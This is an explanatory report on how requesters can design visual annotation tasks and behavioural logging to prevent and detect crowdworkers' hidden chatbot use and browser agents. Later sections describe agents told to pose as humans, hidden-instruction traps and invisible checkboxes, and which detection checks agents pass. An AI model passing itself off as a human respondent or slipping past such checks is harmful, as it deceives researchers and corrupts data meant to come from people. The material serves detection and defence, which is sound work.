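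Some benchmarks also use people to get material that doesn't depend on a model. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) tests whether models can spot invented details, using some false descriptions written by people. Its other examples came from models, including some that the researchers selected with a model's help. If the human writers had secretly used a chatbot, all of the test's examples would have come from models.

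It is unclear how many visual benchmarks contain labels secretly made by AI, and there seems to be no published count. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) states that synthetic data has entered both benchmarks and crowdsourced annotations. For the claim about annotations, it cites Veselovsky and colleagues' study of text summaries, which does not cover visual answer keys.

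### Why model collapse is a different problem

Discussions of AI-made training data often mention model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. In the best-known experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a model, then trained each successor on the output of the one before it. The models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data, and their output deteriorated.

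Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the human data. *Position* (2025) distinguishes between replacing the training data with new model output in each generation, which leaves no human data after the first, and adding the output to the existing data, which shrinks the human share gradually. If the data accumulates, errors probably stay limited even when the human share becomes very small.

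Keeping human data doesn't always prevent collapse, however. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway. Other theoretical work, summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), found that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery after a collapse as nearly impossible. These results rest on different assumptions and definitions of collapse, so they don't establish a single safe percentage of AI labels.

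Neither the *Nature* experiments nor the later work measured secret AI use by annotators. An annotator's chatbot is usually a different model from the one in training, and often a stronger one. The photographs may be real even when a model produced the labels, and a preference label only records a choice between existing answers. A single round of copied labels is therefore more likely to pass on one model's errors and preferences than to start a collapse. Captions are closer to the experiments, because developers may train a VLM on copied captions and annotators may then use that VLM to write more.

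*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studied training on a mixture of synthetic data and newly collected real data. Giving enough weight to the real data prevented collapse, while weighting every example equally was never the best choice. Developers who buy labels can apply this finding only if they know which examples came from people. When crowdworkers secretly use AI, developers mistake some synthetic examples for real ones.

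## Designing visual tasks that people do themselves

Before collecting any labels, a requester can prevent some secret AI use by choosing where to recruit, what form the answers take, and how to pay for and review them. The controlled experiments on prevention all used text tasks or surveys. For visual tasks, the best evidence comes from two large datasets whose makers had people speak and point instead of typing but did not measure how much AI use this prevented.

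### Platform and recruitment

The choice of platform can matter more than any rule on the task page. Xu and Malkin found ten times as much suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific, even though they required an approval rate above 98% on both. A high approval rate therefore didn't keep AI users out. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, but none of the Prolific participants, also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or running several accounts. It is therefore worth asking a platform or data company how it checks identities and stops banned people from opening new accounts.

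Limiting how many labels each person can submit also helps, because a few people account for most AI use and they work fast. In the earlier example, one of the 20 annotators pasted all of their captions and delivered 14% of the total. If everyone submitted the same number, that share would fall to 5%. But the requester would have to recruit more people and would lose the extra work of its best annotators.

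### Speaking instead of typing

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, had annotators describe images aloud to keep VLMs out of its captions. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute built PixMo, a group of datasets for training its Molmo models. The researchers wanted long captions made without commercial VLMs. They expected annotators who typed to mention only a few prominent things, work slowly, and possibly paste in a VLM's answer.

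Instead, annotators described each image aloud. At first, three people spoke about each image for at least 60 seconds. Later, one person spoke for at least 90 seconds, which was more efficient and, according to the researchers, just as good. Speakers had seven questions to cover, including what objects were present and how many, what any text said, and what was in the background. Software transcribed the recordings. A language model that couldn't see the images then merged the transcripts for each image, or tidied up the transcript if there was only one.

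This produced captions for 712,000 images from 1.3 million transcripts. The captions averaged 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a widely used set of typed captions. At 60 to 90 seconds each, the recordings would total roughly 22,000 to 33,000 hours. At $15 an hour, the speaking time alone would cost about $325,000 to $490,000.

Having annotators describe images aloud instead of typing removes most of the time that a chatbot would save. In the earlier example, a 200-word caption took six minutes to type and 90 seconds to get from a chatbot. If annotators must instead speak for 90 seconds, one who first looks at the photograph for 45 seconds needs two and a quarter minutes, while one who spends a minute getting a chatbot's description and then reads it aloud needs two and a half. If these assumed times are roughly right, requiring speech could discourage cheating even if nobody listened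 to the recordings. Some tired annotators may still use a chatbot, because reading aloud takes less effort than thinking of what to say.

The honest spoken caption is also cheaper for the requester, at about 56 cents instead of $1.50 for the same hourly pay.

### Were the human captions better?

Deitke and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a commercial VLM, caption the same images. They trained a second version of one of their models on those captions and compared the two versions in three ways.

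| Test | Trained on spoken human captions | Trained on GPT-4o captions |
|---|---|---|
| Caption score | 54.1 | 52.9 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| Share of wins when people compared answers, ignoring ties | 45% | 55% |

The caption score measures how many of a model's statements fit what people said about an image, and how many of those people's statements the model also made. It may favour the human captions, because people produced the reference descriptions in much the same way, by speaking. It may also favour the GPT-4o captions, because GPT-4o did the matching. The differences were small on all three tests, so the human captions had no clear overall advantage.

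This comparison therefore gives requesters little reason to pay people if they only want useful training captions, especially as VLMs have improved since 2024. The case for spoken captions is stronger when the captions have to be independent of existing models, which was the institute's aim. Independence also matters for benchmarks and for studies of what people notice.

### Whether a recording proves that a person did the work

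Deitke and colleagues call each recording an "audio receipt" proving that the annotator didn't use a VLM. That claim is too strong, because an annotator can read a chatbot's answer aloud.

Software can often tell read speech from spontaneous speech, but it makes too many mistakes to serve as proof. In *Classification of Spontaneous and Scripted Speech for Multilingual Audio*, Elisha, McDowell and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on about 1,900 podcast episodes in 15 languages. The best one recognised 95% of the spontaneous episodes and 77% of the scripted ones. If it did equally well on 1,000 spoken captions, 100 of them read aloud, it would flag 77 of the read captions and 45 of the spontaneous ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

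The classifier could do worse on captions, which last only a minute or so, because it combined scores from many 30-second pieces of each podcast episode. It could also do better, because podcast hosts have more practice than most annotators at making a script sound natural. Simpler methods based on features such as pitch, pauses and speaking rate scored 0.91 on podcasts, but only 0.74 on a French collection and 0.59 on an English one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

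Results on other recordings are more encouraging. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (Rai, Kumar J and colleagues, 2026) tested five classifiers that distinguish read from spontaneous speech in 22 Indian languages. One classifier's accuracy ranged from 79% to 97% depending on the language, and two others did consistently better. Nobody appears to have tested such classifiers on people reading a chatbot's image descriptions aloud.

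A reviewer can also listen for filler words, repetitions and corrections, which *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) treats as signs that a podcast speaker isn't reading a script. PixMo's language model removed these from the final captions, so a requester who wants to check for them later must keep the audio and the raw transcripts. Even then, the check can miss an annotator who skims a chatbot's answer and retells it in their own words, because they will hesitate like anyone else.

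The voice itself may also be artificial. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that synthetic speech has steadily become more natural, and that detecting speech from a new kind of generator remains a fundamental problem. Rilla and colleagues now look optimistic for writing in 2025 that asking for spoken answers makes it nearly impossible for an AI agent to complete a survey by itself.

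Rai and colleagues trained detectors on speech from up to four generators and tested them on speech from two others. A detector trained on one generator detected as little as 7% of the unfamiliar synthetic speech, and one trained on all four detected 51%. The latter recognised at least 97% of the synthetic speech from each generator it was trained on, so a good result on familiar generators is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

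Asking for spoken answers also changes who takes part and what they say. Rilla and colleagues warn that it may favour people with better equipment, and some people won't want to share voice recordings. In randomised survey experiments, Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza found that spoken answers were longer than typed ones but used simpler vocabulary. Spoken answers are therefore fine for listing what is in a photograph, but less suitable when the exact wording of the label matters.

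### Spoken descriptions of video

The Allen Institute for AI later used the same approach for video. For *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 104,000 videos and 431,000 clips from online crowdworkers. Their software cut each video into clips of 10 to 30 seconds, making them shorter where more was happening. Workers watched each clip without sound, described it aloud, and corrected the automatic transcript before submitting it. After the last clip, they described the whole video.

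The finished captions averaged 924 words per video, compared with 547 in the earlier LLaVA-Video-178K dataset. Some of this detail came from a Molmo model that captioned individual frames, and a language model merged its captions with the workers' descriptions. This use of models was disclosed, and a requester who needs purely human descriptions would have to omit these steps.

A worker who is allowed to correct the transcript could mumble a few words and then secretly replace the text with a chatbot's. Requesters who keep both the original transcript and the submitted text would catch this by comparing them.

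Short clips make secret AI use less worthwhile, because a worker who wants a chatbot's help has to capture and upload each clip separately, and a 20-second clip doesn't take long to watch. If a worker watches for 20 seconds, speaks for 60 and corrects the transcript for 30, each clip costs about 46 cents at $15 an hour. A video with four clips costs about $1.83, not counting the final description.

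### Pointing to the evidence

For most other visual tasks, the answer is a choice, a number or a click, so there is nothing to say aloud. A requester can instead ask annotators to mark the part of the image that supports their answer.

PixMo shows that people can do this on a very large scale. Annotators picked something in an image, described it, and clicked on every example of it. Deitke and colleagues collected 2.3 million pairs of questions and points on 223,000 images this way, and found pointing much faster than drawing boxes or outlines. According to the supplement to *Molmo and PixMo*, descriptions had 5.5 points on average, and in 359,000 cases the object wasn't in the image. A smaller set of 79,000 annotations used points to explain answers to questions. The researchers collected the points to train models to locate and count things, so any protection against secret AI use was a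 side benefit.

In the traffic-light example from the first section, the annotator could be asked to click on the arrows on the road sign before choosing between the two answers. They might still ask a chatbot which answer is better, but they would have to find the arrows, and having looked at them, they may notice if the chatbot is wrong. It is better to ask for the click first, because people who have already chosen an answer tend to look for support for it.

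Clark and colleagues asked workers for more evidence when answering questions about videos. Workers watched a clip, captured the frames that showed the answer, and clicked on the relevant objects before answering the question. The page recorded the time in the video and the position of every click. Workers could also mark a question as unanswerable or say they were unsure. The dataset has more than 650,000 questions about 280,000 videos.

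This kind of evidence was still hard for models to produce in January 2026. On the researchers' video pointing test, their own model scored 38.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.0. But developers use these datasets to teach models to point, so the protection will probably weaken.

A click has other limits as evidence. An annotator can get the answer from a chatbot, ask it where to look, and click there. Some judgements also give the annotator nothing in the image to click on, such as which of two accurate descriptions reads better. If an answer mentions a beekeeper who isn't in the photograph, the annotator can highlight the word in the text but can't click on the missing person.

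Nobody seems to have published timings for pointing as an addition to other tasks, but if it takes about five seconds, it would cost about 2 cents at $15 an hour. That adds about 17% to the cost of a 30-second comparison, or roughly $2,100 for 100,000 comparisons. It would add only about 1% to the eight-minute comparisons in *MM-RLHF*. A 15-second spoken reason costs about 6 cents, half as much as the 30-second comparison. The requester could save money by asking for spoken reasons on a random tenth of the items, but annotators would then know which answers they had to explain.

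Boxes and outlines already show where the annotator was working. The main precaution is to leave out automatically suggested shapes, unless the requester wants declared assistance and records it.

### Asking people not to use AI

The most informative experiment on prevention is from July 2023. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues paid 720 Prolific workers £10 an hour to summarise medical abstracts. They randomly assigned each worker to one of nine versions of the task, which combined three kinds of instruction with three technical conditions.

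Some workers received no request about AI, others read an indirect request to use their own words, and others read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring them. The page either worked normally, showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy its text, or blocked copying and pasting. A classifier then estimated how many summaries in each group a model had written.

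| Instruction | Normal page | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request and both technical hurdles reduced AI use by a statistically significant amount, but the indirect request did not. Combining the direct request with either hurdle cut estimated use by a little over 40%, though a model still wrote about one summary in six.

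The direct request may have made people hide their AI use more than it made them stop. On the normal page, it cut the share of workers who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of the share who used it fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Each group had about 80 people, so these figures are imprecise. The request also lowered the quality of the summaries, which kept fewer of the abstract's important terms.

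Xu and Malkin tried a politer request in their survey on Prolific. They explained that they needed the real opinions of real people and asked participants to agree not to use AI. Suspected AI use was 0% among the 50 people who saw the request, compared with 8% among 50 who didn't. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The request had a clearer effect on browser agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three agents through the survey 30 times each with the request and 30 times without. Claude's agent completed 17 runs without the request and none with it, while Perplexity's went from 21 to 7. Gemini's agent always refused. The request won't stop people who use less cautious agents, but adding a sentence takes almost no effort.

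For a visual task, the rule should name specific things annotators might do, such as sending a screenshot to a chatbot or asking it to check an answer. It should also say whether spelling and translation tools are allowed. Annotators who can't tell which answer is right need an alternative to asking a chatbot. When Deitke and colleagues had people compare models' answers, they offered an "I don't know" button, which people used for 2.9% of judgements in one of the studies.

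Some projects can go further and openly supply an AI model. In another part of PixMo, annotators wrote a question about an image, and a language model drafted an answer from a caption and any text in the image. Annotators rejected drafts and explained what was wrong until they were satisfied with the answer. They had less reason to consult a chatbot secretly, and the researchers knew which model had written the answers. This approach is unsuitable when the requester needs an independent human answer.

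### Technical hurdles

Showing text as an image worked in July 2023 because ChatGPT couldn't yet read images, so workers would have had to retype the abstract. OpenAI announced image input that September, and a worker can now send a screenshot. The published version of the study acknowledges this change and advises researchers to update their hurdles as models improve.

The hurdle would not have helped with photographs or charts, because those tasks start from an image. If a chatbot can read the image, the annotator only has to capture it. Rilla and colleagues point out that blocking copying has the same weakness. Blocking pasting can still slow down someone submitting a typed caption or explanation, but it doesn't affect tasks answered with a click, a box or a choice between two answers.

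Blocking paste has drawbacks even for captions. It removes one of the best clues that an annotator used AI, and in Xu and Malkin's survey it lowered AI use but led to more worthless answers.

Researchers still rely on these measures. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) blocked pasting and asked participants to commit to not using chatbots, citing earlier evidence that such steps halve suspected use. If that evidence comes from the 2023 summaries, it is weak support for using these measures in any image task today.

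*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) combined more safeguards in an online writing experiment. Participants worked in full-screen mode, had to show they had read the AI policy, and could not paste in outside text. They got a warning after 30 seconds without moving the mouse or typing. The researchers filtered out about 30 people in one study and 35 in another, but this doesn't show how much AI use the safeguards prevented. Full-screen mode can't stop anyone from photographing the screen with a phone. The inactivity warning would also work poorly for visual tasks, because someone studying a complicated chart may go a minute without touching the mouse.

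Live supervision is the strongest option. Rilla and colleagues suggest video calls in which participants answer aloud. A supervisor paid the same as the annotators doubles the labour cost when watching one person, or adds 20% when watching five. That may be reasonable for a benchmark with a thousand questions, but it is hard to justify for a million training captions.

### Pay and review

Paying per item rewards speed, which makes using a chatbot attractive. Paying by the hour removes that reward, but the requester then pays for slow work. PixMo's minimum speaking times are a useful compromise, since annotators can't earn more by finishing a caption in ten seconds. No experiment seems to have compared these ways of paying for visual tasks.

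Decent hourly pay doesn't solve the problem by itself, as the £10 an hour in the 2023 experiment shows. Shorter tasks may not help much either. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of people in a five-minute survey and 2% in a ten-minute one of using AI. Both surveys paid the same hourly rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bonuses are risky if they reward long or polished text, which chatbots produce easily. Rewarding annotators for correctly labelling unusual pictures, such as a car with a missing wheel, would be safer because models often get these wrong.

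The requester should have people review at least some of the work and tell annotators so, because participants in the captioning experiment sought more outside help when they expected an AI to grade them. The graduate students in that experiment charged a total of about $1.56 per caption, so having them check one caption in ten would add about 16 cents to the average cost of a caption.

### Matching the design to the task

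The costs in this table are based on pay of $15 an hour and the timings used above, plus 15 seconds for capturing and marking a video frame. They exclude platform fees, software and review.

| Task | Design | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long caption | The annotator speaks for 60–90 seconds; the requester keeps the audio and raw transcript | About 56 cents, compared with $1.50 for typing | The annotator can read a chatbot's answer aloud or retell it |
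| Question about an image or chart | The annotator clicks on the evidence, then answers | 2 cents extra | A chatbot can say where to click |
| Preference comparison | The annotator clicks on the deciding detail or gives a short spoken reason, with an "I don't know" option | 2–6 cents extra | Differences in style leave nothing to click on, and a chatbot can supply the reason |
| Marking false statements | The annotator highlights the phrase and clicks on whatever contradicts it | 2 cents extra per phrase | Nobody can click on an object that isn't there |
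| Points, boxes and outlines | The annotator draws by hand, without suggested shapes | Nothing extra | Specialised models and browser agents may learn to draw well enough |
| Video description | The annotator describes clips of 10–30 seconds aloud | About 46 cents per clip | The annotator can record the screen and read out a chatbot's answer |
| Question about a video | The annotator captures the frame that shows the answer and clicks on the evidence | About 6 cents extra | A model that can watch the video may find the right moment |

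## Checking for AI use while the work is being done

The web page on which people annotate can record how they work as well as what they submit. This record, called a behavioural log, can show that a caption appeared all at once or that an annotator left the page before every answer, but not what the annotator did after leaving. The evidence on how well such logs reveal AI use comes mostly from surveys, so applying it to visual tasks involves some guesswork.

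### What a behavioural log records

A short script on the page records when the annotator presses a key, clicks, moves the mouse, copies, pastes, or switches to another window or browser tab. It can also save the copied or pasted text. The requester's server usually records the annotator's IP address.

Suppose an annotator submits the caption "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa next to an open laptop." If they wrote it themselves, they might look at the picture for ten seconds and then type in bursts, deleting a word or two. If they used a chatbot, they might leave the page after three seconds, return 20 seconds later and paste in all 56 characters at once. The second pattern looks suspicious, but an annotator who drafted the caption in a word processor could produce the same one.

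### Logs from 250 survey participants

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin logged how 250 people completed a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They ran five versions of the survey, which mixed multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
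| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | 51 | At least 27.5% |

A single copy or paste was weak evidence of AI use, since 30.7% of the participants who could paste had done one or the other. The researchers looked for patterns instead. They suspected anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted at least once for every open-ended question. The pasted text was sometimes a clue too. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", words from a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

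Finally, the researchers counted anyone who admitted using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, but 38.8% of workers on Mechanical Turk did. The pasting rules had already caught about nine in ten of them.

Xu and Malkin could not know who had used AI, so the percentages in the table are shares of people who behaved suspiciously or confessed. They had tried to get better evidence in a pilot study by randomly assigning 88 students to use AI or not. But the students behaved differently from online workers, who often browse other websites during a survey.

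Two researchers also read the answers and judged whether an AI had written them. Of the participants the researchers suspected, 80% had been flagged by the other rules too. The researchers cleared 11 people whom the rules had flagged and suspected six whom the rules had not. Without knowing who used AI, nobody can say which method was right in those 17 cases.

### Window switching and speed

Suspected AI users switched windows more often than other participants, as you would expect if they were pasting in outside text. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged anyone who switched windows at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This rule and their main rules classified 79.9% of participants the same way.

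Flagging nobody would still have agreed 76.9% of the time, because 153 of the 199 participants in this comparison were not suspects. The rule's F1 score, which combines the share of suspects it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was .545 out of a possible 1. The rule's agreement rate and F1 score together imply that it found 24 of the 46 suspects and also flagged 18 other people.

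Completion time didn't distinguish the workers suspected of using AI either. Their median was 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 seconds for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also clicked about as often as the others.

These comparisons have a serious weakness, because 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific. The figures therefore mostly reflect differences between the two platforms' workers, and they don't show that using AI slows people down. In Almog and colleagues' captioning experiment, pasted captions took about a third as long as the others, so an unusually fast caption is probably a better clue to AI use than an unusually fast survey.

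The suspects also did worse on a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood an explanation, with 67.4% answering correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. When Xu and Malkin gave the question to three leading chatbots, all three got it right. The researchers think that some participants had AI write their open-ended answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Similarly, annotators asked to choose the option they prefer and explain why in writing might choose at random and have a chatbot write a sensible explanation.

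### What happened when the page blocked pasting

Xu and Malkin couldn't apply their pasting rules to the group that couldn't paste, so they checked each person's answers and log by hand and estimated that at least 27.5% had used AI. This is far below 83.7%, but the two figures come from different methods.

About 29% of participants gave useless answers, either replying "yes" or "no" to open-ended questions or writing something irrelevant, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data. Another 13.7% of responses had no keystroke record, which suggests that some people had tampered with the page. Requesters should therefore look more closely at any response with a missing log.

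Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do, which seems right for captions too.

### Which traces visual tasks leave

Annotators usually send a chatbot a screenshot of the image, so the log contains no copied text, and Xu and Malkin's first rule would miss most AI use in captioning. They added the second rule partly because people can also send chatbots screenshots of surveys. The second rule still works for captions because the annotator has to get the chatbot's text onto the page.

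Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, a website where researchers compare survey platforms, defines text as manually typed if the log contains at least one keystroke and no paste, and the text never grows by more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes. A separate check flags typing faster than about 160 words a minute. These tests catch text that software inserts, but not a chatbot's caption that a person retypes. Xu and Malkin suggest also studying typing rhythm and counting deletions, which might distinguish composing from retyping, though nobody seems to have tested this on captions.

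| Task | Possible trace of a chatbot's answer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Typed caption | A paste, or steady typing after a long pause | The annotator drafted or planned the caption first |
| Spoken caption | A window switch before the recording | The annotator looked up a word |
| Question about an image or chart | A window switch, then a click or a few keystrokes | The annotator used a calculator |
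| Preference comparison | Copied answers, a window switch, or a pasted reason | The annotator checked a fact |
| Marking false statements | Copied text from the description | The annotator looked up an unfamiliar term |
| Points, boxes and outlines | Usually none, because the annotator still does the drawing | Not applicable |

The table extends the survey findings to visual work by reasoning rather than measurement. A choice between two answers is particularly hard to monitor. If the annotator consults a chatbot on a phone, the log may show only a pause and a click, just as it might if the annotator had thought carefully about the answer.

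Requesters should examine logs item by item, because people tend to seek help with only part of a job. In the chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 40% of the affected submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the median time between the first and last messages was 29% of the study. An annotator who copies answers only for difficult charts could therefore have a normal average time across the batch. Showing one item per page lets requesters match each logged event to an item.

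One window switch is very weak evidence of AI use, but a switch before nearly every difficult item in several batches is worth investigating. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining such signals for each worker across studies. Excluding the 5% of workers who used ChatGPT most would have cut the share of affected submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. This is the largest reduction that removing those workers could achieve, because it assumes the platform can identify all of them.

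### What platforms and data companies monitor

Prolific offers two automatic "authenticity checks", one for people who use chatbots and one for bots and agents. According to Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks*, the first looks for 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting and switching tabs, and doesn't analyse the words people write. Prolific says 98.7% of its flags were correct in the company's own tests.

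The chatbot check works in AI TaskBuilder, Prolific's tool for AI data tasks, but only on free-text questions, so it could cover typed captions and written reasons. Prolific advises against using it for studies that have no free text, need only very short answers or require outside research. These limits exclude most answers given by clicking, drawing boxes or choosing options, and much of the AI use that Sehgal and colleagues found, which often involved such answers.

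The bot check covers every type of question, including those answered with a click. Prolific reports that the check made no mistakes in testing, but the company sells the service that the check protects. Prolific also warns in *How to add authenticity checks to your Qualtrics study* that honest behaviour, such as using accessibility tools, can produce a "mixed" result, so a requester who sees one should look at the log before accusing anyone.

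CloudResearch, which also recruits people for online research, describes broader surveillance. It says it checks government identity documents against a selfie and analyses session recordings, typing, mouse movements and response times. It claims that AI agents can't complete the identity check, but an account's owner can still pass it and then use an agent. Bradley promises Prolific's customers a refund if they find an agent in their data, but this doesn't help customers who fail to notice one.

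Network checks look for one person using several accounts. Survey Data Quality Lab's versions flag responses from the same internet address or device, and groups of five or more from the same location. These checks could expose an annotator who spreads AI-written work over several accounts. They would also flag everyone in a labelling office, so a requester who works with a data company needs to know where the company's annotators work.

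Some data companies check random screenshots of contractors' desktops, as Bob did in his reviewing job. Suppose a company takes 48 screenshots at random times in an eight-hour day. If a contractor has a chatbot on the screen for a tenth of the day, there is an over 99% chance that at least one screenshot shows it, compared with about 10% if it is there for only one minute. Screenshots are therefore good at finding the heavy users who account for most AI use, provided that somebody looks at the screenshots and the chatbot isn't on a phone.

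### Checks aimed at browser agents

Browser agents don't need to take a screenshot to a separate chatbot and bring back the answer, so they may leave none of the traces that a person using a chatbot usually leaves. Agents also differ in the traces they leave. When Xu and Malkin ran agents through their survey in February 2026, Perplexity's agent triggered paste events, while Claude's entered text without triggering any keyboard events. The missing keyboard events were themselves a clue, because the log still recorded other activity.

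Requesters can also add traps that people don't notice or can easily handle. One is a checkbox that is invisible on the screen but present in the page's code, where an agent that reads the code may tick it. Another is a picture that resembles a famous optical illusion but isn't one. For example, a requester can take the illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and make one line longer. A person sees the difference, but a model may repeat the textbook answer that the lines are equal, just as it may report two legs on a three-legged bird.

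The best published result for separating people from agents comes from a video check, in which participants watch a short clip that shows four numbers one after another and type them in. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites a March 2026 manuscript by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed the check, while agents passed in 17% of 240 runs. The check probably worked because agents at the time relied mainly on page text and still images. It may soon stop working, since some models can already process video.

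In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla and three co-authors report testing a wider set of checks in January and February 2026. They had each of nine agents complete a survey 40 times and told it to pose as a human of a given age and sex. The averages here weight each agent equally.

| Check | Average share of runs that passed | Range among the nine agents |
|---|---|---|
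| Leaving an invisible checkbox empty | 41% | 0–97% |
| Not following a hidden instruction (the most effective version) | 44% | 0–100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, Google's score for telling people from bots | 66% | 0–100% |
| Not trying to paste | 78% | 0–100% |
| Answering a question about a false illusion | 86% | 57–100% |
| Not admitting AI use | 94% | 60–100% |
| Passing Cloudflare, a service that detects automated traffic | 100% | 100% |

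The ranges are more useful than the averages, because a requester doesn't know which agents annotators will use. Several checks caught one agent every time but never caught another. Every agent failed at least one check in some runs, so combining checks works better than relying on any single one.

The low rate of confession is probably due to the instruction to pose as a human. In Xu and Malkin's tests, which gave no such instruction, agents from Perplexity and Anthropic admitted AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Asking about AI use takes little effort, but it is likely to catch only users who neglect to tell their agents to hide it.

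Agents differed from people most clearly in the content of their written answers. Their timing and other behaviour were much closer to people's, especially for the free agents that anyone can run on their own computer. This is a problem for visual tasks that people answer with clicks, because they produce no text to examine.

### Checks that have weakened

Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, no longer separate people from AI agents. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), agents built on three small language models passed every attention check in a test survey, including one with pictures. The models couldn't see the pictures, so they relied on the descriptions and file names that web pages attach to images.

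When the researchers replaced the descriptive file names with neutral labels, the agents' success on the picture check fell towards chance. Requesters should take the same precaution, since a file called "three-legged-bird" reveals the answer to an annotation question. But a small vision-language model still did well on the check with neutral labels, because it could look at the images. Two other such models never finished the survey, mainly because they failed to plan their next steps. Larger models are probably much better at planning.

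Simple image recognition is also no longer a useful barrier. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, OpenAI's agent Operator correctly identified the brands behind two logos and was unaffected by hidden questions. It failed only on requests for a video response or a screen capture, and sometimes on requests for a signature or long grids of ratings.

False illusions are also becoming less useful, as the 86% pass rate in the table suggests. The agents tested used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now much weaker than the best models, so current agents would probably do better on most of these checks. A requester who adopts a published check should first try it on the latest agents and on a few trusted people.

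Old checks still catch careless people, who are a separate problem from AI use. Different checks also catch different people. In one study by Rilla and colleagues, 16 participants repeated a word from a hidden instruction, but only two of them had low reCAPTCHA scores. A few other participants passed every check but submitted identical nonsense.

### A person with a chatbot passes the agent checks

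These traps aren't designed to catch someone who works through the page personally and asks a chatbot for the answers. That person leaves the invisible checkbox empty and moves the mouse like any other human. They watch the video, type the four numbers and go back to pasting photographs into the chatbot.

Prolific treats simple bots, AI agents and people using AI help as separate threats that need different checks. If a data company says it "checks for AI" but only checks for bots, its delivery could contain no agents and still include thousands of answers that people copied from an AI model. The requester should ask whether the company looks for agents or for people using AI help, on which types of task, and who has tested the method.

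For most visual work at present, workers using chatbots are probably a bigger concern than AI agents, since Gordon and colleagues found few agents outside Mechanical Turk.

Requesters can use both kinds of check on a short trial batch before the main job. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and then inviting back only the people who gave high-quality responses. In annotation, the requester could log a paid trial of 20 images and add a video check. This would screen out people who cheat from the start, but not those who begin using AI once they are tired or behind schedule, so the log should continue during the main job.

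### Privacy and consent

Many annotators use their own computers at home, so a screenshot of their desktop can show private messages, bank details or another client's confidential work. A log of clicks on the labelling page reveals little about their lives. Requesters should therefore collect the least intrusive record that lets them check for AI use.

For a captioning task, it is usually enough for a requester to record the time and length of each paste, without saving text the annotator later deletes, which might include a password pasted by mistake. The requester will then miss clues in the deleted text, such as "Ask ChatGPT". For tasks that involve drawing boxes and outlines, there is no reason to record what people type.

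WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log input patterns instead of sensitive content, and to check that methods using internet addresses comply with EU data protection rules.

Annotators should know about the monitoring before they accept the work. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that the page would record their IP address, typing, clicks and mouse movements, and they paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells participants that its checks are based on how they complete a study, not on what they write. A requester who separately logs written or pasted text has to disclose that too.

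Consent to screen recording means less when refusing costs someone their income. A Prolific worker who dislikes it can pick another study, but a contractor halfway through a three-month project may have no other work. It is fairest to ask before the contractor joins and to offer a different project to anyone who declines.

Emphasizing monitoring too much can also affect the work. Rilla and colleagues warn that making AI very noticeable in a study can make participants suspicious or change how they behave. A short, factual notice is better than repeated warnings.

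Xu and Malkin consider screen recording a last resort because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. They suggest that platforms could instead offer locked-down browsers like those used for remote exams, which prevent people from opening other programs. These would collect less private information than a recording, but neither method can detect AI use on a separate phone.

Like live supervision, screen recording is easier to justify for a small test set than for a huge collection of training captions. For the captions, requesters would catch most of the heaviest AI users by logging pastes. Requesters who record screens should pay annotators extra and delete the recordings once the review and any appeals are over.

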